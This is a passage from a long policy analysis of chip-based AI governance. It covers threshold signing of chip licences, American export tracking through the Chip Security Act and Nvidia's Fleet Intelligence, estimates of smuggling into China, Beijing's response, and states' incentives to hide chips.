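If no extension is possible, a single refusal stops every chip on 1 April. The refusing state would normally stop its own chips too, which limits how often it could credibly threaten to refuse. A state with few AI chips has less to lose, so it can demand more.

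The worst case is that one state no longer needs permission to run its chips and refuses to give its rivals permission to run theirs. Suppose it finds an exploit in January, frees its own chips by March and then refuses to sign. On 1 April its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running. In the earlier example of a one-sided failure, the rival could still do permitted work during the nine months it took to free its chips. Here the rivals could not do even that work, and they would lose any AI systems they were using for cyber defence or to search for an exploit.

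If one signature is enough for an extension, the rivals can keep their own chips running. But the old rules would still bind them, and the violator could veto any update that lifted those rules. A single approver could also avoid stricter rules. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all three approvers to sign stricter rules, but one of them also signs a secret extension of the old rules and uses it in a few data centers. The chips there could not detect that the new rules exist.

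If an extension takes two of three signatures, a state needs a partner for either abuse. Two states acting together could refuse to extend the rules unless the third made concessions, though their own chips would stop too if the third refused. They would have far more power if two signatures were also enough to write new rules. They could slow down a type of chip that only the third state used much, without affecting their own. And because an update can change who approves later updates, they could remove the third state's key. If the third approver were a bloc of American allies, China would expect to be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto over new rules.

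If an extension needs signatures from k of n approvers, any k states can secretly keep the old rules, and any n − k + 1 states can block an extension. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so requiring more signatures makes the first abuse harder and the second easier. No number of signatures prevents both completely. With three approvers and k = 2, no state can do either alone. With only the United States and China, one state can always do one or the other, which is a good reason to include a third approver even if it has few chips.

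Adding many more approvers would make the agreement hard to change. Every approver must consent to a new rule, so the one least worried about a danger decides whether the chips guard against it. If each approver had an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, a group of three would unanimously accept it 73 percent of the time, and a group of ten would do so 35 percent of the time.

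The same arithmetic applies to stolen and destroyed keys. Petrie recommends requiring several parties' keys to issue a licence, so that stealing one key isn't enough to unlock chips. But if every key is necessary, an enemy who destroys all copies of one can disable the chips permanently. If any three of five keys are enough, an attacker would have to steal three to unlock the chips or destroy every copy of three to disable them. Petrie also suggests keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is especially important because his design builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already in use.

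### Limiting abuse of shared control

The controls are hardest to abuse if nobody can use them to stop the chips. In a verification-only agreement, an owner knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse. Other states may draw conclusions from a refusal, but they can't switch off the chips. If states want enforcement, they can limit the damage from abuse in several ways.

**A permitted minimum.** Chips whose rules have expired could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The basic rules might allow any work on small clusters with slow outside connections, plus specific tasks that authorities had permanently approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards. A refusal to renew would then halt frontier development but leave many hospitals and businesses running, so it would be much less effective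 as blackmail. The basic rules would not let the states denied renewal catch up with a state that had removed the controls from its own chips.

The minimum is hard to set. If chips could always run at 10 percent of normal speed, a country with a million of them would still have the equivalent of 100,000 at full speed, enough for a frontier training run. A limit on cluster size would prevent that, but the chips would have to verify how they were connected. Permanent approval is risky too, because people may discover only later what a model can do. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early flexHEGs could support such a minimum.

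Chips could prove which version of the rules they are running and block any return to an earlier one. That would expose a secret extension on any declared chip, but a state could still run the old rules on chips it had reported missing.

**Numbered signatures.** Each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates. After signing the stricter rules in March, the processor would not sign an extension of the old ones for the same period. This addresses the secret extension more directly because it would also cover missing chips. But other states would need to be sure that no other copy of the key existed. Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key, and they leave the details to future research.

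If chip owners may decline updates, they will install only those that give them more freedom, so the rules can loosen but no majority can later tighten them. This could work if the first rules were very strict, perhaps adopted after a serious accident. They might ban all work above a moderate amount of computation, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. But nobody could lower the original limit as algorithms improved.

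Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, which don't require a common rulemaker. A state locks its chips into rules that even it can't change for a fixed time, and uses the chips to prove this to its rival. The rival does the same. If both promise to renew well before the commitments expire, a missed renewal gives warning that one of them intends to leave. Neither state holds a key to the other's chips, so neither can shut down the other's chips, but neither can make the other accept a repair.

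### Keeping the power to repair

Most of these protections make it harder to fix a flaw once someone finds it. Nobody can correct a mistake in a permanent permitted minimum, or in rules that can only loosen, without the owner's cooperation. If every approver has to sign a repair, a state that is exploiting the flaw can veto the repair.

A chip can't distinguish a repair from an abuse of power, because both are signed instructions to change its behavior. Petrie and Aarne suggest different approval thresholds for different changes, for example a simple majority to adjust a number within a fixed range and a supermajority to replace the whole system. This helps with routine adjustments, but fixing a serious flaw often requires new code, which could include abusive changes along with the repair.

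States could instead reward owners for installing repairs. Aarne and Petrie note that updated chips could block the sharing of advanced models with chips that can't prove they have a recent version. An owner who declined a repair would keep its computing power but lose access to new models. This would work well on companies and on countries that depend on others' models, but poorly on the United States or China, which can develop their own.

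One compromise for the two main rivals would be to let two of the three approvers issue an emergency repair that lapses after a month unless the third also signs. An abusive restriction disguised as a repair would then end within a month, provided the two could not issue it again. But a genuine repair would also lapse after a month if the third approver was the state exploiting the flaw and refused to sign.

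## American tracking of exported chips and China's objections

When the United States tracks the chips it exports, it makes the rules alone and exempts its own data centers, whereas shared keys and vetoes are meant for states that have agreed on common rules. Of the three ways to rely on chip controls, tracking is the closest to being put into practice. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared a tracking requirement for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to run its tracking software.

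### How many chips smugglers take to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nobody can count the chips that reach China despite the restrictions, so researchers rely on indictments, press investigations and sellers' advertisements.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from simulating two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers and send some of them to China. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training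 compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first method counts alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (computing power measured in H100s). The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles and gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate of a fifth is lower partly because its total includes computing rented abroad. Excluding rented computing would raise its estimate to about 27 percent.

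Counted as physical chips, the estimates for each year are close:

| Year | Earlier estimate (90 percent range) | Epoch AI's estimate (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk, a newsletter: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three also depend on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. For example, if investigators know of 130,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent.

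Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. In one case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections had found about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

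Trade statistics provide some separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

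Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. A year later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. But in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. That could be true even if high estimates of smuggling are correct, because smugglers pose as legitimate customers.

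### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to make it harder for honest-looking customers to pass chips on. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, the bill's main House sponsor, sets out the scheme in detail. Congress has since changed the wording, but the draft shows what the sponsors wanted.

Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. Chips would need the mechanism before being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would apply to exports to allies as well as to suspected transit countries, but only to products sold for AI data centers.

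The mechanism need not be in the chip, so the draft could take effect as law without any change to hardware. It would allow periodic audits at the customer's site, regular certifications by an American company that kept continuous control of the chips, timed replies to a trusted server, or any other method that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

A licensed exporter would have to tell Commerce promptly if it had credible information that a chip was away from its approved location, that someone other than the approved user was using it, or that anyone had tampered with the mechanism or tried to. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

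The draft expressly does not require Commerce to demand mechanisms that could hinder a chip's working, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip outside an approved area). It also does not require Commerce to demand location checks built into the hardware. But it does not forbid off-switches. The draft would direct Commerce to spend up to two years studying improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and then, within another two years, to require any it had identified. A later administration that wanted off-switches could argue that this gave it the power to impose them.

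### From a bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and Huizenga and the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster brought a version to the House the same month. The bill originally gave Commerce six months to require location checks. The August draft, which Huizenga meant to attach to that year's defence bill, allowed a year. The proposal did not become law in 2025.

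On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, as Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million to carry out through 2031. In June Huizenga offered another version for the next defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would begin with an assessment, in consultation with other departments and the public, of which mechanisms could work reliably. This is more cautious than the 2025 draft, which would have required location checks first and a study of improvements afterwards.

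Senate leaders put the bill into their defence package in July, along with two others on chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, approved them on 3 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that all three are to go into the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the bill's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it still seems to allow either electronic checks or audits.

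The other measures deal with ways around a location rule. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in chip exports and block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, so that a president could not license sales of the chips that are now smuggled. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

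Commerce's November rule on such rentals took effect without that law. It requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a product that could meet a requirement of this kind, a tool for data-center operators called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia introduced it in late 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), the operator installs a small program on each server. The program sends readings on temperature, power, faults and usage to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the whole fleet on one screen. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers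 can check what it collects.

The readings include location, which Nvidia's software estimates from data on the GPU and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without that check. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024, so the generation smuggled most that year has the weaker protection.

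Fleet Intelligence did little against smuggling while it was voluntary. As Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could show US auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

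Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement and, according to TechRadar, has not disclosed any penalties. The roughly 100,000 GPUs now in the system are about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Operators still administer the servers, so one who sells chips to a smuggler can remove the agent first. But the operator cannot easily keep reporting a full inventory after the sale. If Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs had all been enrolled with working attestation, a shortfall of 50,000 would have shown up at the next report, rather than through import records and site visits.

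### Industry objections and Foster's stronger plan

Nvidia's announcement weakened one of the industry's arguments against chip tracking. Eastland recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Location checks are now available as a product for chip owners who cooperate, but no one has yet shown that a check can withstand an owner who works with smugglers.

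Objections about security and trade are stronger. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that a hidden way to control a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers would seek as eagerly as governments would use it. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found weaknesses. His argument is good against remote off-switches but weaker against signed location reports, which give an attacker no command to send. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, comparing it to the feature that lets people find their lost phones. But Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for a neocloud that has to run it to buy chips.

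Exporters also fear that foreign customers will buy untracked chips from other suppliers. Huizenga's 2025 draft would respond to this risk by requiring regular assessments of foreign competitors, and it would let Commerce extend American export rules to some foreign-made chips. Few buyers now have an equally good alternative to Nvidia, so the objection will matter more as competitors improve.

Foster, who worked as a physicist before entering Congress, originally wanted to go further than tracking. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he would propose rules to verify where chips were and to prevent a chip from starting up without a proper export licence. The second part amounts to an operating licence, which would do much more against smuggling, because a smuggled chip that only has a tracker can stop reporting its location and still run for its whole working life. If chips needed a new licence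 every 90 days and lasted four years, a smuggler's customer could use a chip for at most about 6 percent of its life. The August 2025 draft kept the location checks but did not require a way to stop unlicensed chips from running.

### China's complaint about backdoors

The Chinese government reacted to the proposals before Congress had passed any of them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export rules, and to provide documents. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control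 them remotely.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and it had other reasons to discourage purchases. Washington had blocked the H20 in April and allowed it again in July. Beijing then restricted imports itself, which suited its policy of moving buyers to domestic chips. The complaint may have been partly a pretext, but the threat it described had a real basis, since Foster had publicly proposed that American chips should not start without an American licence.

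In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China had objected again when the three bills entered the Senate's defence package. By then Beijing was objecting to American control of the whole supply chain as well as to functions inside a chip.

### Coercion through network hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that many global networks run through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where everyone else already is. Countries therefore depend on each other less evenly than economists often expect. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

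Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Banks built it for convenience, but governments later used it first for intelligence and then for coercion. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for oil.

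The AI chip industry also has hubs, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication. Export controls already use them as chokepoints, but only at the moment of sale. If Washington stops all sales to a country, the chips already there keep running. Assuming that chips last four years and that the country bought them at a steady rate, it loses about a quarter of its stock in the first year. Operating licences would extend control to a chip's whole life, and a country whose licences needed renewal every 90 days could lose the use of all its chips within three months.

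Tracking alone lets Washington monitor exported chips but gives it no new means of cutting off access to them. A record of where every exported chip is and who uses it would help Commerce find smugglers, but it would also help an intelligence agency map a foreign country's AI industry or choose targets for sabotage. Farrell and Newman's history of SWIFT gives buyers reason to wonder how long the information would be used only for its original purpose.

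### Why a promise may not reassure the buyer

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, and the 2025 draft does not require anything that could. Chinese, Malaysian or Emirati buyers might still worry, even if they believe both statements.

American policy changes quickly. In 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20 to China and then permitted them again, all within about four months. In 2026 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers case by case, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there. A data center lasts longer than most of these policies. If a buyer thought there was a 5 percent chance each year that Washington would order a shutdown, the chance over four years would be about 19 percent. The order would probably come during a crisis, when the buyer most needed the chips and Washington had the most to gain from breaking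 its promise, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

The buyer cannot check the promise either. Anyone can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but the firmware underneath it is proprietary, and the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A future update could add a restriction. As an American company, Nvidia would have to obey a lawful order from the US government, whatever it had told customers.

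A buyer can defeat a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the cluster from the internet, but a location check needs a connection. The buyer could put a filter between the chip and the server that passes only the server's random number and the chip's signed reply. But a chip with a backdoor might still treat one particular "random" number as a command to stop. The buyer could prevent that by hashing the server's number together with one of its own before the chip sees it. The server could still confirm that the reply was fresh, but it could no longer choose what reached the chip. This would remove one hidden channel, but it would not reveal a timer inside the chip that stopped it on a set date, or help against an operating licence.

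Reassuring the customer would therefore require something closer to the joint reviews and shared designs that rivals might use for an agreement. The customer has little reason to accept less, but an exporter that suspects the customer has little incentive to offer that much.

### Whether tracking helps to enforce export controls

Tracking would probably help, mostly by exposing diversion through companies that look legitimate. Suppose exporters ship a million tracked chips, 3 percent end up in China and stop reporting, and repairs or network faults silence 2 percent of the rest at any time. Investigators would see about 49,000 silent chips, of which 61 percent would be smuggled. A front company's chips tend to vanish together, while faults are scattered, so investigators would not have to investigate each chip separately. CNAS adds that they could trace each missing chip to the exporter and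 the buyers who had handled it, so the government could punish the right people and Nvidia could cut off their supply.

Commerce has few export investigators, though. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with an annual budget of $55 million for all of Commerce's export enforcement. Tracking makes each investigator more productive, but someone still has to visit the site and bring a case. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends measures that don't rely on any function in the chip, such as certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills. These complement location checks because they apply at the point of sale and in transit, while location checks are most useful after delivery.

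Tracking would not address rented computing or the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already delivered. But it would cost the government about $12 million over five years, and would be worth having if it prevented the smuggling of a few hundred H100s a year. The hardware does not have to be tamper-proof for tracking to benefit export policy, because a check that a determined state could defeat may still catch a broker who relabels servers as tea or toys.

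### Whether tracking makes the rivalry more stable

Enforcing export controls successfully would not by itself make the United States and China less likely to race or to attack each other. Tracking chips gives China no information about American AI projects and does not limit them. It helps preserve the American lead, and a lagging state that expects the gap to grow has more reason to act before it does. Some models of AI races suggest that a larger lead could reduce risk, because states that are nearly tied may be the most tempted to cut corners on safety. But in those models the leader has to use its lead to slow down, and the US government has shown little interest in doing so.

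Better information could still calm American fears. If the number of smuggled H100-equivalents could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, officials who plan for the worst will assume the higher figure. A reliable tracker would narrow that range for future exports, though not for chips that have already disappeared.

Some supporters make the more ambitious claim that tracking would permit wider exports. Huizenga's 2025 draft expresses the hope that it would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners, and CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues make similar arguments. For example, if Washington will tolerate losing 10,000 chips a year to smuggling through a certain country, and expects 20 percent of shipments to be smuggled, it can approve 50,000 chips. If tracking reduces that share to 2 percent, it can approve 500,000. The country would get more computing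 power, Nvidia would sell more chips, and fewer governments would have a grievance against American controls.

Events in November 2026 did not bear this out. Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for some neoclouds that month, but Commerce also added licence requirements, with some exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Commerce might loosen the requirements once tracking is shown to work, and the 2025 draft would have it recommend such changes. But the draft does not oblige Commerce to adopt them, so a foreign government that accepts tracking has no guarantee of getting more chips in return.

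The argument hardly applies to China. The US government objects to selling advanced chips there because of who would use them and for what, and a tracker confirming that the chips had arrived in Shanghai would not address that objection. Controls that limited how the chips were used might address it, but they would resemble the remote power over chips that the Chinese government complained about in 2025.

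Export tracking may also make a later agreement between the two countries harder. Chinese officials would have first encountered the technology as an American tool for denying them chips, and might see any later proposal for mutual verification as the same policy renamed. American negotiators could reduce that suspicion by offering a jointly designed device and installing it in American data centers first, but no export-control bill proposes this. Tracking would still give engineers experience with landmark servers, attestation and spoofing that inspectors could use under a treaty.

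## How reliance changes what states build, hide and hurry

A government that expects to depend on hardware controls will start adjusting before they take effect. It may build chips that no rival can switch off, hide unrestricted ones, or hurry to finish work that the controls will soon prevent. American export controls have led China to build its own chips and stockpile foreign ones. No agreement yet imposes hardware controls on both sides, so any account of how states would react to one is a prediction.

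### Paying more for chips that nobody else can stop

A cheaper foreign chip can be a bad purchase if its supplier might shut it down. In the earlier example, a 5 percent annual risk of a shutdown comes to about 19 percent over a chip's four-year life. Suppose the foreign chip costs 100. If a shutdown would cost the buyer only the price of a replacement, the buyer should pay up to 119 for an equally good domestic chip. If the shutdown would also interrupt work worth 1,000, the buyer should pay up to 309.

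Beijing is keener on Chinese chips than Chinese companies are, partly because a company considers only its own losses, while a government must also consider what would happen if every data center stopped in the same week. The consultant Paul Triolo says developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia's chips, Pak (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, concedes that Chinese chips are slower but argues that their supply is assured, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

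The extra cost depends on which foreign chip the buyer could otherwise get. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300, which has almost seven times the peak speed, costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. A memory shortage has since pushed the Huawei chip's price above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), Inc. Russia reports, citing Reuters. At that price, Nvidia's chip offers more than six times as much computing per dollar.

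But Chinese companies can't legally import a B300. On the unofficial market, a server with eight of Nvidia's older H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is at least 750,000 yuan per chip, three times the price of Huawei's chip, for about twice the arithmetic speed. The restrictions have made Huawei's chip the cheaper source of raw computation, though Nvidia's better software offsets some of that advantage.

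Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

These shares are a poor guide to how much computing China can do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million, but that Huawei's will provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and only a fifth of the newest generation from China's main producer is usable. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to grow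 from about 7 times to 17.5 times next year.

Software has been another obstacle. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that China can train frontier models without American hardware.

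### Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200

Beijing has rationed Nvidia chips, letting in enough to help developers but not enough to take Huawei's customers. The policy took shape after Washington's short-lived ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. ServerNews reports that the ban alarmed Chinese officials, who began urging companies to switch to domestic chips. Washington later lifted the ban, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, but the officials kept discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips.

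The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. Licences became available in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved sales of 272,000 older-generation chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

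Beijing held back most of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States had approved for Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), it told leading developers in July that they could apply for some if they said how many they needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips and save Nvidia's for training. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called this access temporary relief that left the goal of self-sufficiency unchanged. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

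By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Measured by arithmetic speed, the chips in Hong Kong amount to about two thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Beijing is leaving them there despite a severe shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and engineers at three leading developers say the shortage has slowed their research. This is strong evidence that Beijing will give up a great deal to avoid depending on American chips.

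### Whether American controls caused the shift

American controls sped up China's move to domestic chips but did not start it. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before Washington restricted sales to Huawei. Beijing's own policy also sustains the move. When Washington relaxed its rules on the H200, Chinese companies wanted to buy it, but their government obstructed them. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep protecting its chipmakers through procurement rules whatever Washington does.

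There is also good evidence that controls accelerated the shift. Federal Reserve researchers cited by Lawfare found that after the controls, Chinese firms turned to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls persuaded Chinese companies as well as officials that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional". Investors seem to agree. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the day after Washington restricted rented chips in November, shares in two AI developers fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent.

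More demand does not automatically produce more chips, however. Huawei already can't make enough for its customers, and the Institute for Progress argues that American sales would therefore add to China's computing power without displacing domestic production. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the growth of China's chip industry does not show that the controls have failed, because they are meant to widen the gap in AI computing power.

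Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how large that gap might become in two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show American computing power as a multiple of what is available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
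|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese output grew quickly, the United States would, on these estimates, still have five times as much computing power as China in 2030. That is the same ratio as under looser controls with slow Chinese growth, and the US lead in 2027 would be larger. Faster Chinese production therefore would not cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030. It may do so later, and by then much more of China's computing would run on chips that Washington can't track or restrict.

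### The Cold War comparison

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, describes how the Soviet Union got around the embargo, with about 1,000 KGB agents working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. The US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

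Yet the embargo did not make the Soviet Union self-reliant. Its factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. Managers at one chemical plant had British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times.

CoCom therefore does not support the idea that cutting off a rival always creates a competitor. The result depends on how well the rival can use the technology it obtains, and Chinese firms have been far better at using it than Soviet firms were. Chinese firms learned from foreign companies and now make about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells.

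Chips have proved harder. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points to a 2023 Huawei phone and DeepSeek's 2025 model as signs that China is adapting, but Epoch AI's more recent figures show it falling further behind in speed per chip. China has adapted much better in designing models than in making the hardware to train them. It still relies on foreign memory chips, as the Soviet Union relied on foreign machinery.

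Any control that a supplier builds into its exported chips gradually weakens as buyers switch to other chips. Before the November rule on rented chips, the Institute for Progress forecast that about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027 would come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. An American mechanism could not affect the rest. A second supply chain would also add factories for inspectors to monitor under a mutual agreement, which is why *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chip production concentrated.

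China might find it easier to accept shared limits if it had its own chips, because it would have less to fear from a hidden American switch and its engineers could build their own guarantee processors for shared devices. However, the loss of American control over chip exports would make an agreement harder to verify.

### Hidden chips as insurance

A state that intends to keep an agreement may still want some chips outside it. If its rival cheats, or the shared controls turn out to have a flaw, those chips would let it respond at once. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, a small sum for a great power to spend on that protection.

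A cautious state and a cheating one would hide the same chips. *The Closing Window* warns that governments may stockpile chips before a ban to keep unmonitored computing power afterwards, and that they may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centers. A rival can't tell whether such a site holds a reserve, a forbidden project or ordinary military computers, so it has reason to build a reserve too.

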